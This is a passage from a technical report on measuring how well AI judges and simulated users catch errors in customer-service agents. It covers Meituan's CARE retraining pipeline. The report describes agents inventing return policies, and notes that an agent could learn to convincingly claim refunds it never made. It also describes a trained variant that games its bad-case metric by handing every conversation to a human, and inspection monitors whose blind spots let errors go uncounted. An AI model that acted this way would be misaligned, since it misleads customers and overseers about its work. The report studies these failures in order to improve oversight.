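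The profiles also drew on data that a company testing a new service would lack. GPT-4o had extracted each one from a real person's conversation, including what that person understood about the problem. Even then, a profile mainly makes the simulated user sound and act like a person, and a simulated customer who writes short, ungrammatical messages can still invent an email address.

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, tested whether existing measures of simulated users detect faults in them. They started from real sessions in which people had built things such as web apps and games with an agent, and had GPT-5.6 Terra replay each person's part. They then planted ten faults, one at a time, such as telling the simulated user to approve broken work, favour one agent, pursue a different goal, or state every requirement at the start. A set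 of measures counted as detecting a fault if at least one of its measures reliably scored the faulty users lower than the unmodified ones.

Three earlier sets of measures, including the one from SimulatorArena, detected five or six of the ten faults. All three missed the simulated user who favoured one agent, although the favouritism changed the agents' scores and rankings. Their combined scores were even higher for simulated users who approved broken work. Zhou and colleagues' own set detected all ten faults, but it had an advantage, because they also chose the faults and because a set with more measures has more chances to meet the criterion. None of the ten faults was an invented fact, such as a false order number, so the results don't show how well any of these measures would work in an audit of customer service.

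Zhou and colleagues then compared six simulated users on 351 real sessions. The one from SimulatorArena ranked the agents most similarly to the reference ranking, but their own better reproduced how people behave, both in general and in individual sessions. A company that only wants to know which of two agents is better might prefer the SimulatorArena one. A grounding audit examines individual conversations, so it needs simulated users that keep to their own facts, and a correct ranking is weak evidence that they do.

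Developers can also test their check on the simulated user by adding faults on purpose. In the order-118 test, they could tell the simulated customer to give a wrong order number in 20 runs and to quote the returns policy in another 20. If the check doesn't flag most of these runs, they have little reason to trust it on the rest.

### Agreement with readers and planted errors

A judge can agree closely with human readers and still miss many errors. Suppose 5 of 100 replies are faulty and the judge flags none. A reader who finds all five faults agrees with the judge on 95 replies, but a less careful reader who finds only two agrees on 98, which makes the judge look better. SOTOPIA-TOM and Proxy State-Based Evaluation report agreement above 90% for their judges, but this is weak evidence about how many errors those judges miss.

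If testers plant the errors themselves, they know where each one is, and a missed error counts against the judge even if no reader would have noticed it. *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses this method for conversations about machine-learning papers, biomedical research and company filings. Each test item pairs two conversations about the same material, one of which has a single flaw in one turn. There are seven types of flaw: the assistant invents an answer that the document doesn't contain, refuses a question that the document answers, contradicts itself, evades the question, buries the answer, forgets an earlier instruction, or guesses what an ambiguous question means instead of asking.

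The judge gets credit only if it correctly identifies the better conversation, the turn that contains the flaw, and the flaw's type. If each conversation had five turns, a judge guessing at random would pick the better conversation half the time but get all three answers right only once in 70 attempts.

If the two conversations were otherwise identical, the judge could find the flaw just by comparing them. GPT-5.5 therefore wrote them separately, but put both assistants under the same pressure. When the planned flaw was an invented answer, for example, both users asked about something that the document didn't cover, and only one assistant replied that it didn't have the answer. GPT-5.5 then checked that the flaw appeared only in the planned turn and that the document supported every other claim. Of 1,200 pairs, 821 passed these checks.

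Tang and colleagues gave 21 judges and all the remaining pairs ratings on one scale, as if each judge had played a match against each pair. The chance that judge j solves pair q is

θ_j / (θ_j + θ_q),

where θ is the strength of each. They report the strengths as Elo ratings, like those in chess, on which a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. The last two columns of the table use this formula to estimate each judge's chance of solving a typical pair, meaning one with the median rating for its type of flaw.

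| Judge | Rating | Invented answer | Failure to ask for clarification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1959 | 99.8% | 92% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1867 | 99.7% | 88% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1695 | 99% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1510 | 98% | 48% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1307 | 93% | 22% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 762 | 38% | 1% |

Invented answers and unnecessary refusals were the easiest flaws to identify, and failures to ask for clarification were the hardest. A company that tests judges by planting only invented answers could therefore conclude that almost any judge is good enough.

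The result for invented answers probably overstates how easily a grounding audit would catch them. Tang and colleagues suggest that judges can check an invented answer against the document, but their formal definition of the task gives the judge only the two conversations. A judge without the document could still notice that one assistant admitted ignorance where the other was confident, but a live service has no second conversation to compare. When the judges instead scored conversations one at a time from 1 to 10, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave sound conversations over four points more than flawed ones on average, while the gap for the three weakest judges was less than one point.

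Weak judges also tended to call every flaw an evasion. The worst of them overused that label by 41.6 percentage points. Even so, leaving the type of flaw out of the scoring barely changed the judges' ranking (a rank correlation of 0.968). A company choosing a judge could leave out the type, but an engineer fixing the agent needs to know whether it invented a policy or avoided a question.

The model that plants the errors should not be one of the judges under test. GPT-5.5 ranked second when it wrote the conversations, but it dropped to seventh when Claude Opus 4.7 wrote them, and Opus rose from eleventh to third. The other 19 judges kept almost the same order.

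Even planted errors can have faulty labels. The researchers read a random 120 of the 703 pairs on which the judges' results differed and found 17 that were ambiguous or wrongly labelled, mostly among those that judges found hardest. They removed these 17, then the hardest 5% of the rest (34 pairs). If the 583 unread pairs had problems at the same 14% rate, about 80 of them were faulty, so removing 34 pairs can't have removed them all. The remaining faulty pairs probably matter most for the best judges, because some of their few recorded mistakes may be correct verdicts.

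### When the labels follow a different rule

Many tests of hallucination detectors take their labels from a program or a language model that compares each answer with a short reference answer. Valjakka and colleagues show how much the result depends on the comparison rule. Under one rule, an answer fails if it contains any claim that the reference doesn't support. Under the other, it fails only if it contradicts the reference or includes a specific claim that is false. Suppose the reference answer is "30 days", and the shop accepts returns in its branches but doesn't collect them. An answer that says "30 days, at any of our branches" fails only under the first rule, while "30 days, and we'll collect the item" fails under both.

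| Answer | Absent from the reference? | Contradicted by it? | First rule | Second rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "30 days." | No | No | Sound | Sound |
| "30 days, and you can return them in a branch." | Yes, the branch | No | Faulty | Sound |
| "30 days, and we'll collect them." | Yes, the collection | No | Faulty | Faulty, because it is false |
| "60 days." | Yes | Yes | Faulty | Faulty |

The two rules disagree only on the second answer, but answers with a true extra detail are common. Of 300 answers by Mistral-7B, the human reader judged 153 faulty and 147 sound. With instructions based on the first rule, GPT-5.4 flagged all 153 faulty answers but also 144 of the 147 sound ones. With instructions based on the second rule, it flagged 40 sound answers and missed 17 faulty ones, and its kappa with the human labels rose from 0.02 to 0.62.

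If a benchmark had used GPT-5.4's first set of labels as the truth, a judge that agreed with the human reader on every answer would have scored 52%, because the benchmark would have counted the judge's 144 correct passes as misses. A judge that flagged every answer would have scored 99%.

An experiment by Valjakka and colleagues supports this explanation. When they removed the extra details from a set of answers, the share of sound answers that a judge wrongly flagged under the first rule fell from 52.9% to 23.2%. The length of the instructions didn't seem to matter. In a test with GPT-5-mini, changing the rule made a detectable difference, but adding more structure to either set of instructions did not.

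A more capable model doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. On the same Mistral answers, Claude Opus 4.7 had a kappa of 0.69 with the first instructions and 0.71 with the second, so it seems to have tolerated true extra details either way. Rewording the instructions helps when a judge applies the wrong rule, but not when it can't find the error. With the second instructions, Llama-3-8B wrongly flagged only two sound answers but missed 117 of the 153 faulty ones. Tang and colleagues also rewrote their prompt four times for Opus 4.7, but no version brought it up to the level of its predecessor, Opus 4.6.

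A grounding audit should use the first rule, provided the judge compares the reply with what the agent had seen and not with a reference answer. Under the second rule, the agent's lucky guess about three business days would be labelled sound, and a judge that caught it would be penalised. So before a company scores a judge, it has to make sure that its human readers and its judge apply the same rule to the same material.

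### Correcting the reported rate

Once a company knows how often its judge misses faults and raises false alarms, it can correct the reported error rate. The usual method is the Rogan-Gladen correction, named after a 1978 paper and familiar from medical screening.

The judge's flags come from two sources. If p is the true rate of faulty conversations, the judge flags a share of them equal to its sensitivity, and it also flags a share of the sound ones equal to 1 − specificity:

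reported rate = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity).

Solving for p gives

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose the shop's judge, which reported 6%, has a sensitivity of 0.40 and a specificity of 0.98. The true rate is then (0.06 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.40 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.04 / 0.38, or about 10.5%. In 1,000 conversations, about 105 would be faulty and 895 sound. The judge would correctly flag 42 of the faulty ones and wrongly flag 18 of the sound ones, for a total of 60 flags, which is the reported 6%.

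The answer changes sharply with specificity, because most conversations are sound.

| Specificity | False alarms per 1,000 sound conversations | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 15.0% |
| 0.98 | 20 | 10.5% |
| 0.95 | 50 | 2.9% |
| 0.94 | 60 | 0% |
| 0.93 | 70 | −3.0% |

At a specificity of 0.95, false alarms account for nearly all of the reported 6%, and the corrected rate is less than half of that. At 0.93, the formula gives an impossible negative rate, because such a judge would flag about 7% of conversations even if all were sound. Either the judge's specificity on this batch is higher than measured, or chance has produced fewer flags than usual. Sensitivity matters less. With specificity at 0.98, raising sensitivity from 0.30 to 0.50 lowers the corrected rate from 14.3% to 8.3%.

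The formula can't turn a reported error rate of zero into a useful estimate. If specificity is below 1, the corrected rate is negative. If specificity is exactly 1, the corrected rate is zero whatever the sensitivity, so a judge that catches 5% of faults gets the same result as one that catches 95%. A gate that never flags anything has a sensitivity of 0 and a specificity of 1, so the formula becomes 0/0, as Zhang and colleagues point out for the food-ordering agent's gate.

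When a judge flags no conversations, we can still set an upper limit on the true fault rate, but only if we have measured the judge's sensitivity. Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.40 flags none of 1,000 conversations. If its true chance of flagging a conversation were 0.3%, it would flag at least one conversation in about 95% of such batches. The true fault rate is therefore probably below 0.3% / 0.40, or 0.75%. For 100 conversations, the limit is about 7.5%.

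### How many conversations people have to read

Reading only the conversations that the judge flagged shows how many flags are right, but it can't reveal what the judge missed. To measure sensitivity, people have to read conversations without regard to the judge's verdict and find the faulty ones themselves. Only the faulty ones count towards the estimate. If sensitivity is around 0.40, the number of faulty conversations needed for a 95% margin of error of ±d is about

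1.96² × 0.40 × 0.60 / d².

The table illustrates this for a random sample. The last column gives the corrected rate at each end of the margin, with a reported rate of 6% and specificity fixed at 0.98.

| Margin on sensitivity | Faulty conversations needed | To read if 10% are faulty | To read if 2% are faulty | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.20 | 23 | 230 | 1,150 | 6.9% to 22.2% |
| ±0.10 | 92 | 920 | 4,600 | 8.3% to 14.3% |
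| ±0.05 | 369 | 3,690 | 18,450 | 9.3% to 12.1% |

About 90 faulty conversations is a sensible minimum for estimating recall, which means reading around 900 if one in ten is faulty. An estimate from a handful of faults is nearly useless because it is so uncertain. Zhang and colleagues, for example, calculated a recall of 22% from nine recurring problems, with a 95% interval from 6% to 55%.

The same 900 conversations would include more than 800 sound ones, enough to measure a specificity of 0.98 to within about 0.01. Even that margin matters, because specificity strongly affects the result. Given both margins, the corrected rate of 10.5% could range from about 7% to 14%.

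Reading 900 conversations also gives the shop a direct estimate of its error rate, with no correction and a margin of only about two percentage points, so the judge adds nothing for that batch. The correction is worthwhile when the shop reuses the judge's sensitivity and specificity for many later batches that nobody reads. Reusing them works only while the judge, its instructions and the agent's typical faults stay the same. If a new version of the agent stops inventing policies but starts claiming refunds it never made, the old sensitivity may no longer apply, and people have to read a new sample.

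Human readers miss faults too, especially those that are invisible in the transcript. If they miss the same faults as the judge, the judge's measured sensitivity will be too high and the corrected rate too low. Readers should therefore have the same tool record and source documents as an informed judge.

Planting errors makes it easier to collect 90 faulty conversations, but the measured sensitivity depends heavily on which errors the testers choose. For Mohammadi's judge, it would have been 100% if the test had used only the invented voucher and 2% if it had used only the other invented sentences. To get a realistic figure, the shop could plant each type of error as often as its readers find it in real conversations, word it in many different ways, and then check the result against the real faults they have found.

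## Using the judge's reports to revise or retrain the agent

A company can send a judge's report back to the agent and ask for a better answer, or it can collect many reports and retrain the agent's model on them. In both cases a wrong report does more damage than it would in an audit, because it changes the agent's behaviour.

### Revising an answer

Kumar and colleagues tested revision on IFEval, whose prompts contain constraints that a program can check, such as length or required keywords. Gemini 2.5 Flash reviewed 1,080 responses written by Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B, which were subject to 1,664 constraints. The model that wrote each response then revised it, and the program checked the constraints again. A second judge would have been a poor choice for this last step because it could have shared the first judge's mistakes and counted them as improvements.

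For comparison, the researchers also tested giving the models a bare request to revise and giving them a perfect list of the failed constraints. They then repeated the experiment with Llama on 300 HaluEval questions and 300 arithmetic word problems from GSM8K.

| Feedback | IFEval: constraints met | HaluEval: answers correct | GSM8K: solutions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
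| Blind judge | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| Informed judge | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| Bare request to revise | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| Perfect error report | 90% | 81% | 91% |

On IFEval, the models fixed about as many constraints after the blind judge's reports (90) as after a bare request (98), but they broke 331 satisfied constraints after the reports and only 56 after the bare request. The judge had wrongly flagged 185 of the 331. It hadn't mentioned the other 146, which the models broke while editing something else. The informed judge's reports were not clearly better than the bare request, and they did slightly worse on a subset of 300 responses.

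The loss grew with each round of blind feedback. On that subset, the share of constraints met fell from 85.1% to 73.1% after one round, 70.6% after two and 68.3% after three. Acting only on the judge's most serious complaint reduced the one-round loss from 10.1 points to 3.8.

The blind condition on IFEval is harsher than most real ones because the judge saw only the response and couldn't know what the prompt required. Deployed judges usually see the user's request but may not see the operator's instructions. For example, a shop's judge might read the customer's messages but not the returns policy. To imitate this, Kumar and colleagues later showed the judge a version of each request with the constraints removed. Feedback from this judge lowered the share of constraints met by 8.0 points, and by 8.0 and 8.4 points in two repeats. They call this nearly as harmful as hiding the whole prompt,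 which lowered the share by 12 points on the same responses, but showing the judge the request seems to have prevented about a third of the loss.

The HaluEval experiment is also realistic, since the blind judge was given the question and lacked only the source knowledge. Its feedback lowered the score by 3.7 points, and a request to revise without feedback lowered it by 3.0, so most of the harm may have come from revising at all. On GSM8K, the request without feedback was the worst option, and Llama turned 69 of 265 correct solutions into incorrect ones. The researchers suggest that a model can check a constraint by rereading the prompt, but has nothing new to consult when checking a finished calculation.

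With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, blind feedback again lowered the results on all three collections, by 9.2, 7.3 and 3.7 points. Informed feedback raised them by 7.1, 15.7 and 5.7 points. Because the benefit of informed feedback depended on the judge, it is less well established than the harm from blind feedback. Both revising models were small, though, and a stronger agent might ignore more of the judge's wrong complaints.

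Even good feedback may fix only the current answer. If a judge's report gives the return window for order 118 as 30 days, the agent can correct its message without opening the policy, and it may well give the next customer another made-up figure.

### A teacher that knows what went wrong

Retraining tries to change the habit. One method, on-policy self-distillation, applies Vashist and Vapnik's idea of privileged information to language models. Robert and Qader (2026), in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, describe how it works for mathematics. A model, the student, attempts a problem. A copy of the same model, the teacher, receives the problem along with privileged information such as the solution. The teacher writes nothing. At each position n in the student's attempt, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and training moves the student's probabilities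 towards the teacher's. The gap between them is

Dₙ = Σᵥ p_T(v) · log [p_T(v) / p_S(v)],

where p_T(v) and p_S(v) are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to token v.

Suppose the student, after looking up order 118, has a 90% chance of answering at once and a 10% chance of opening the policy. The teacher's input includes the diagnosis that the agent invented a return window, and the teacher gives these options 20% and 80%. If each option is treated as a single token, the gap is 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.9) + 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.1), or about 1.36, and it reaches zero when the student matches the teacher. The student's input never includes the diagnosis, so it has to learn to open the policy based on the conversation alone, which will also be available in live service.

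The method can also train the student to guess. If the teacher is given the 30-day window, it will favour "30 days" wherever the student is about to name a figure, and the student may learn to state the figure without looking it up. *DemoPSD* (2026) describes this problem as privileged information leakage. This is especially bad for grounding, because the student would habitually give a figure that was correct only by luck and would become false when the policy changed.

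If the hidden fact varies unpredictably, the student may learn nothing. *PAST* (2026) proves this with a task in which a string of zeros and ones is correct only if all its digits are the same. The student chooses each digit at random. The teacher is given a random digit that the student can't see and repeats it, so it is always right. But that digit is equally likely to be zero or one, so on average the teacher's advice matches the student's existing random choices.

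Experiments also suggest caution about giving the teacher privileged information. In *DOPD* (2026), giving extra information only to the teacher helped a little early in training and hurt later. In *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026) found that a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, gained 1.8 points on maths problems when its teacher had no solution, 1.7 when the teacher had the answer to a different problem, 2.4 when it had the full worked reasoning, and 3.1 when it had a polished solution. The student could learn even when the teacher had no solution because the teacher used a reasoning mode that was switched off while the student wrote its attempts.

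### CARE: from a failed conversation to a new model

Jiang and colleagues use self-distillation in CARE, the system that trains the food-delivery agent of the Chinese company Meituan. They wanted to replace GPT-5.4 with an in-house 31-billion-parameter model built on the open-weight Gemma 4. They first trained the in-house model on past conversations from the existing service, then put it through five rounds of the following steps.

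An external model inspects the new agent's live conversations around the clock. The inspecting models see the dialogue, the tool calls and results, the state of the order and the applicable policy, so they are informed judges in this report's terms. They don't see earlier quality labels and scores, the names of models and experiments, or release information. Jiang and colleagues call the inspection "evidence-blinded", which is misleading because the models do see the evidence. One model ranks conversations by how suspicious they are, another analyses the ones selected, and a separate reviewer challenges the analysis. A conversation counts as a confirmed bad case only if the reviewer agrees and the record identifies a single faulty turn with complete evidence.

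In one confirmed case, a customer had paid for an order that the merchant never confirmed. The agent looked up an older order from a different merchant and reported that it had been delivered. When the customer corrected the agent, it acknowledged the mistake but then displayed the wrong order again. A tool had kept returning the wrong order, so the model may not have been the only cause.

The next step is to determine whether the fault lies in the model, its instructions, a tool, the inspection or the infrastructure. Where feasible, the system replays the conversation and changes one component at a time. Only faults attributed to the model lead to training. Broken tools are sent to engineers, because training on those faults would teach the model to work around them.

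For each model fault, the system cuts the conversation just before the first wrong decision and keeps exactly what the agent could see at that point. GPT-5.6 Sol then proposes the smallest correction, and an independent verifier checks it. To address the leakage problem, the repair can't use facts that emerged later. If a tool reported only that a meal had not been picked up, and the agent claimed that the kitchen was still preparing it, the repair may remove the claim but not replace it with a status the agent learned later. For order 118, a repair could have the agent open the policy but not state the 30 days.

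In training, the student makes its own decision at the point where the conversation was cut. The teacher, a frozen copy of the student from the start of the round, also sees the original error, the diagnosis, the policy in force at the time and the repair. The final round used only 280 repairs. When Jiang and colleagues instead trained the model to imitate the repairs directly, it began to issue tool calls without stopping. When they trained it to prefer each repair to the original error, it handed conversations to a human in the first turn. That version passed only 15.1% of simulated cases, but its bad-case rate was 1.88%, because an agent that hands everything over has few chances to make mistakes. They do not report a run in which the teacher saw a diagnosis from an unrelated conversation, which would show how much the correct diagnosis contributes.

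Before release, each new version faces 559 simulated cases. A case passes if the agent takes the required steps, does nothing prohibited and leaves the business records in the right state. The same inspection procedure then looks for bad cases in the simulated conversations. The release score is

S = ½ × [simulation accuracy + (100 − bad-case rate)],

and it must be at least as high as that of the version in service. A live comparison with GPT-5.4 follows, and a person approves the release.

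### Five rounds of results

The first two columns of figures come from the simulation, and the last compares customer satisfaction in live service, in percentage points.

| Version | Simulation accuracy | Confirmed bad cases | Satisfaction relative to GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first round | 93.0% | 6.42% | −4.6 |
| Round 1 | 93.1% | 4.35% | −8.0 |
| Round 2 | 94.6% | 4.72% | −4.9 |
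| Round 3 | 95.3% | 4.47% | −3.1 |
| Round 4 | 95.2% | 4.11% | +0.3 |
| Round 5 | 94.1% | 1.97% | +1.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.8% | 4.60% | – |

Nearly all of the fall in bad cases came in the first and last rounds. The final rate of 1.97% is 11 conversations, compared with about 36 at the start and 26 for GPT-5.4. Chance is unlikely to explain differences this large. But Jiang and colleagues chose the final version from four variants scored on the same 559 cases, which tends to make the chosen version look better than it is. The other three had rates between 1.79% and 2.87%, so selection can't explain most of the improvement. Engineers also changed the software around the model between versions, which may have contributed.

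Simulation accuracy rose by only 1.1 points, or about six cases, over the five rounds. It fell in the last round and ended 2.7 points below GPT-5.4's. The final agent makes fewer mistakes that the inspection confirms, but it still fails more simulated cases than the system it was meant to replace. Customers seem about equally satisfied with the two, since neither of the last two differences in satisfaction is statistically significant.

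### Errors that the inspection misses

The operator measured all of this itself, and it used the same inspection procedure to choose the failures for training and to count the bad cases afterwards. Suppose an agent makes 100 errors, of which the inspection can detect 60. Training removes 42 of the detectable errors and none of the others. The inspection now finds 18 errors, a fall of 70%, which is close to CARE's 69%, but the true number has fallen only from 100 to 58. The inspection's sensitivity has also dropped, from 0.60 to 0.31, so a company that corrected the new count with the old sensitivity would estimate 30 errors instead of 58.

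Several of CARE's safeguards don't address this problem. Hiding the model's name keeps the inspectors from favouring the new version, and using separate cases for training and testing prevents the agent from passing by memorising repairs. But an error that the inspectors don't recognise goes uncounted in any set of cases. The reviewer receives only conversations the screening model passes on, so it mainly removes false alarms. CARE also sends some conversations with low suspicion scores for full analysis, which can reveal errors that the screening model misses, but not errors that the analyst and reviewer would accept. Conversations the reviewer judges acceptable become examples of good behaviour for the screening model, which can then learn to miss the same errors as the reviewer.

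The simulator's records are a better safeguard because they don't depend on what the agent claims or what the inspectors believe. The simulation could expose an agent that had learned to convincingly claim refunds it hadn't made, or to skip a required lookup, if one of the 559 cases tests for that behavior. The agent also improved least on the simulation.

Customer ratings are independent of the inspection too, but they are a weak test of grounding. The customer with order 118 would probably have given the agent five stars, because she left believing her refund was on its way.

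The most direct test would be to have people read random samples of conversations from before and after training, with the full evidence but without knowing which version they were reading. Jiang and colleagues have not yet reported how their bad-case rate compares with human labels. A cheaper but weaker test would be a second inspection, done with a different model and not used to choose the training cases.
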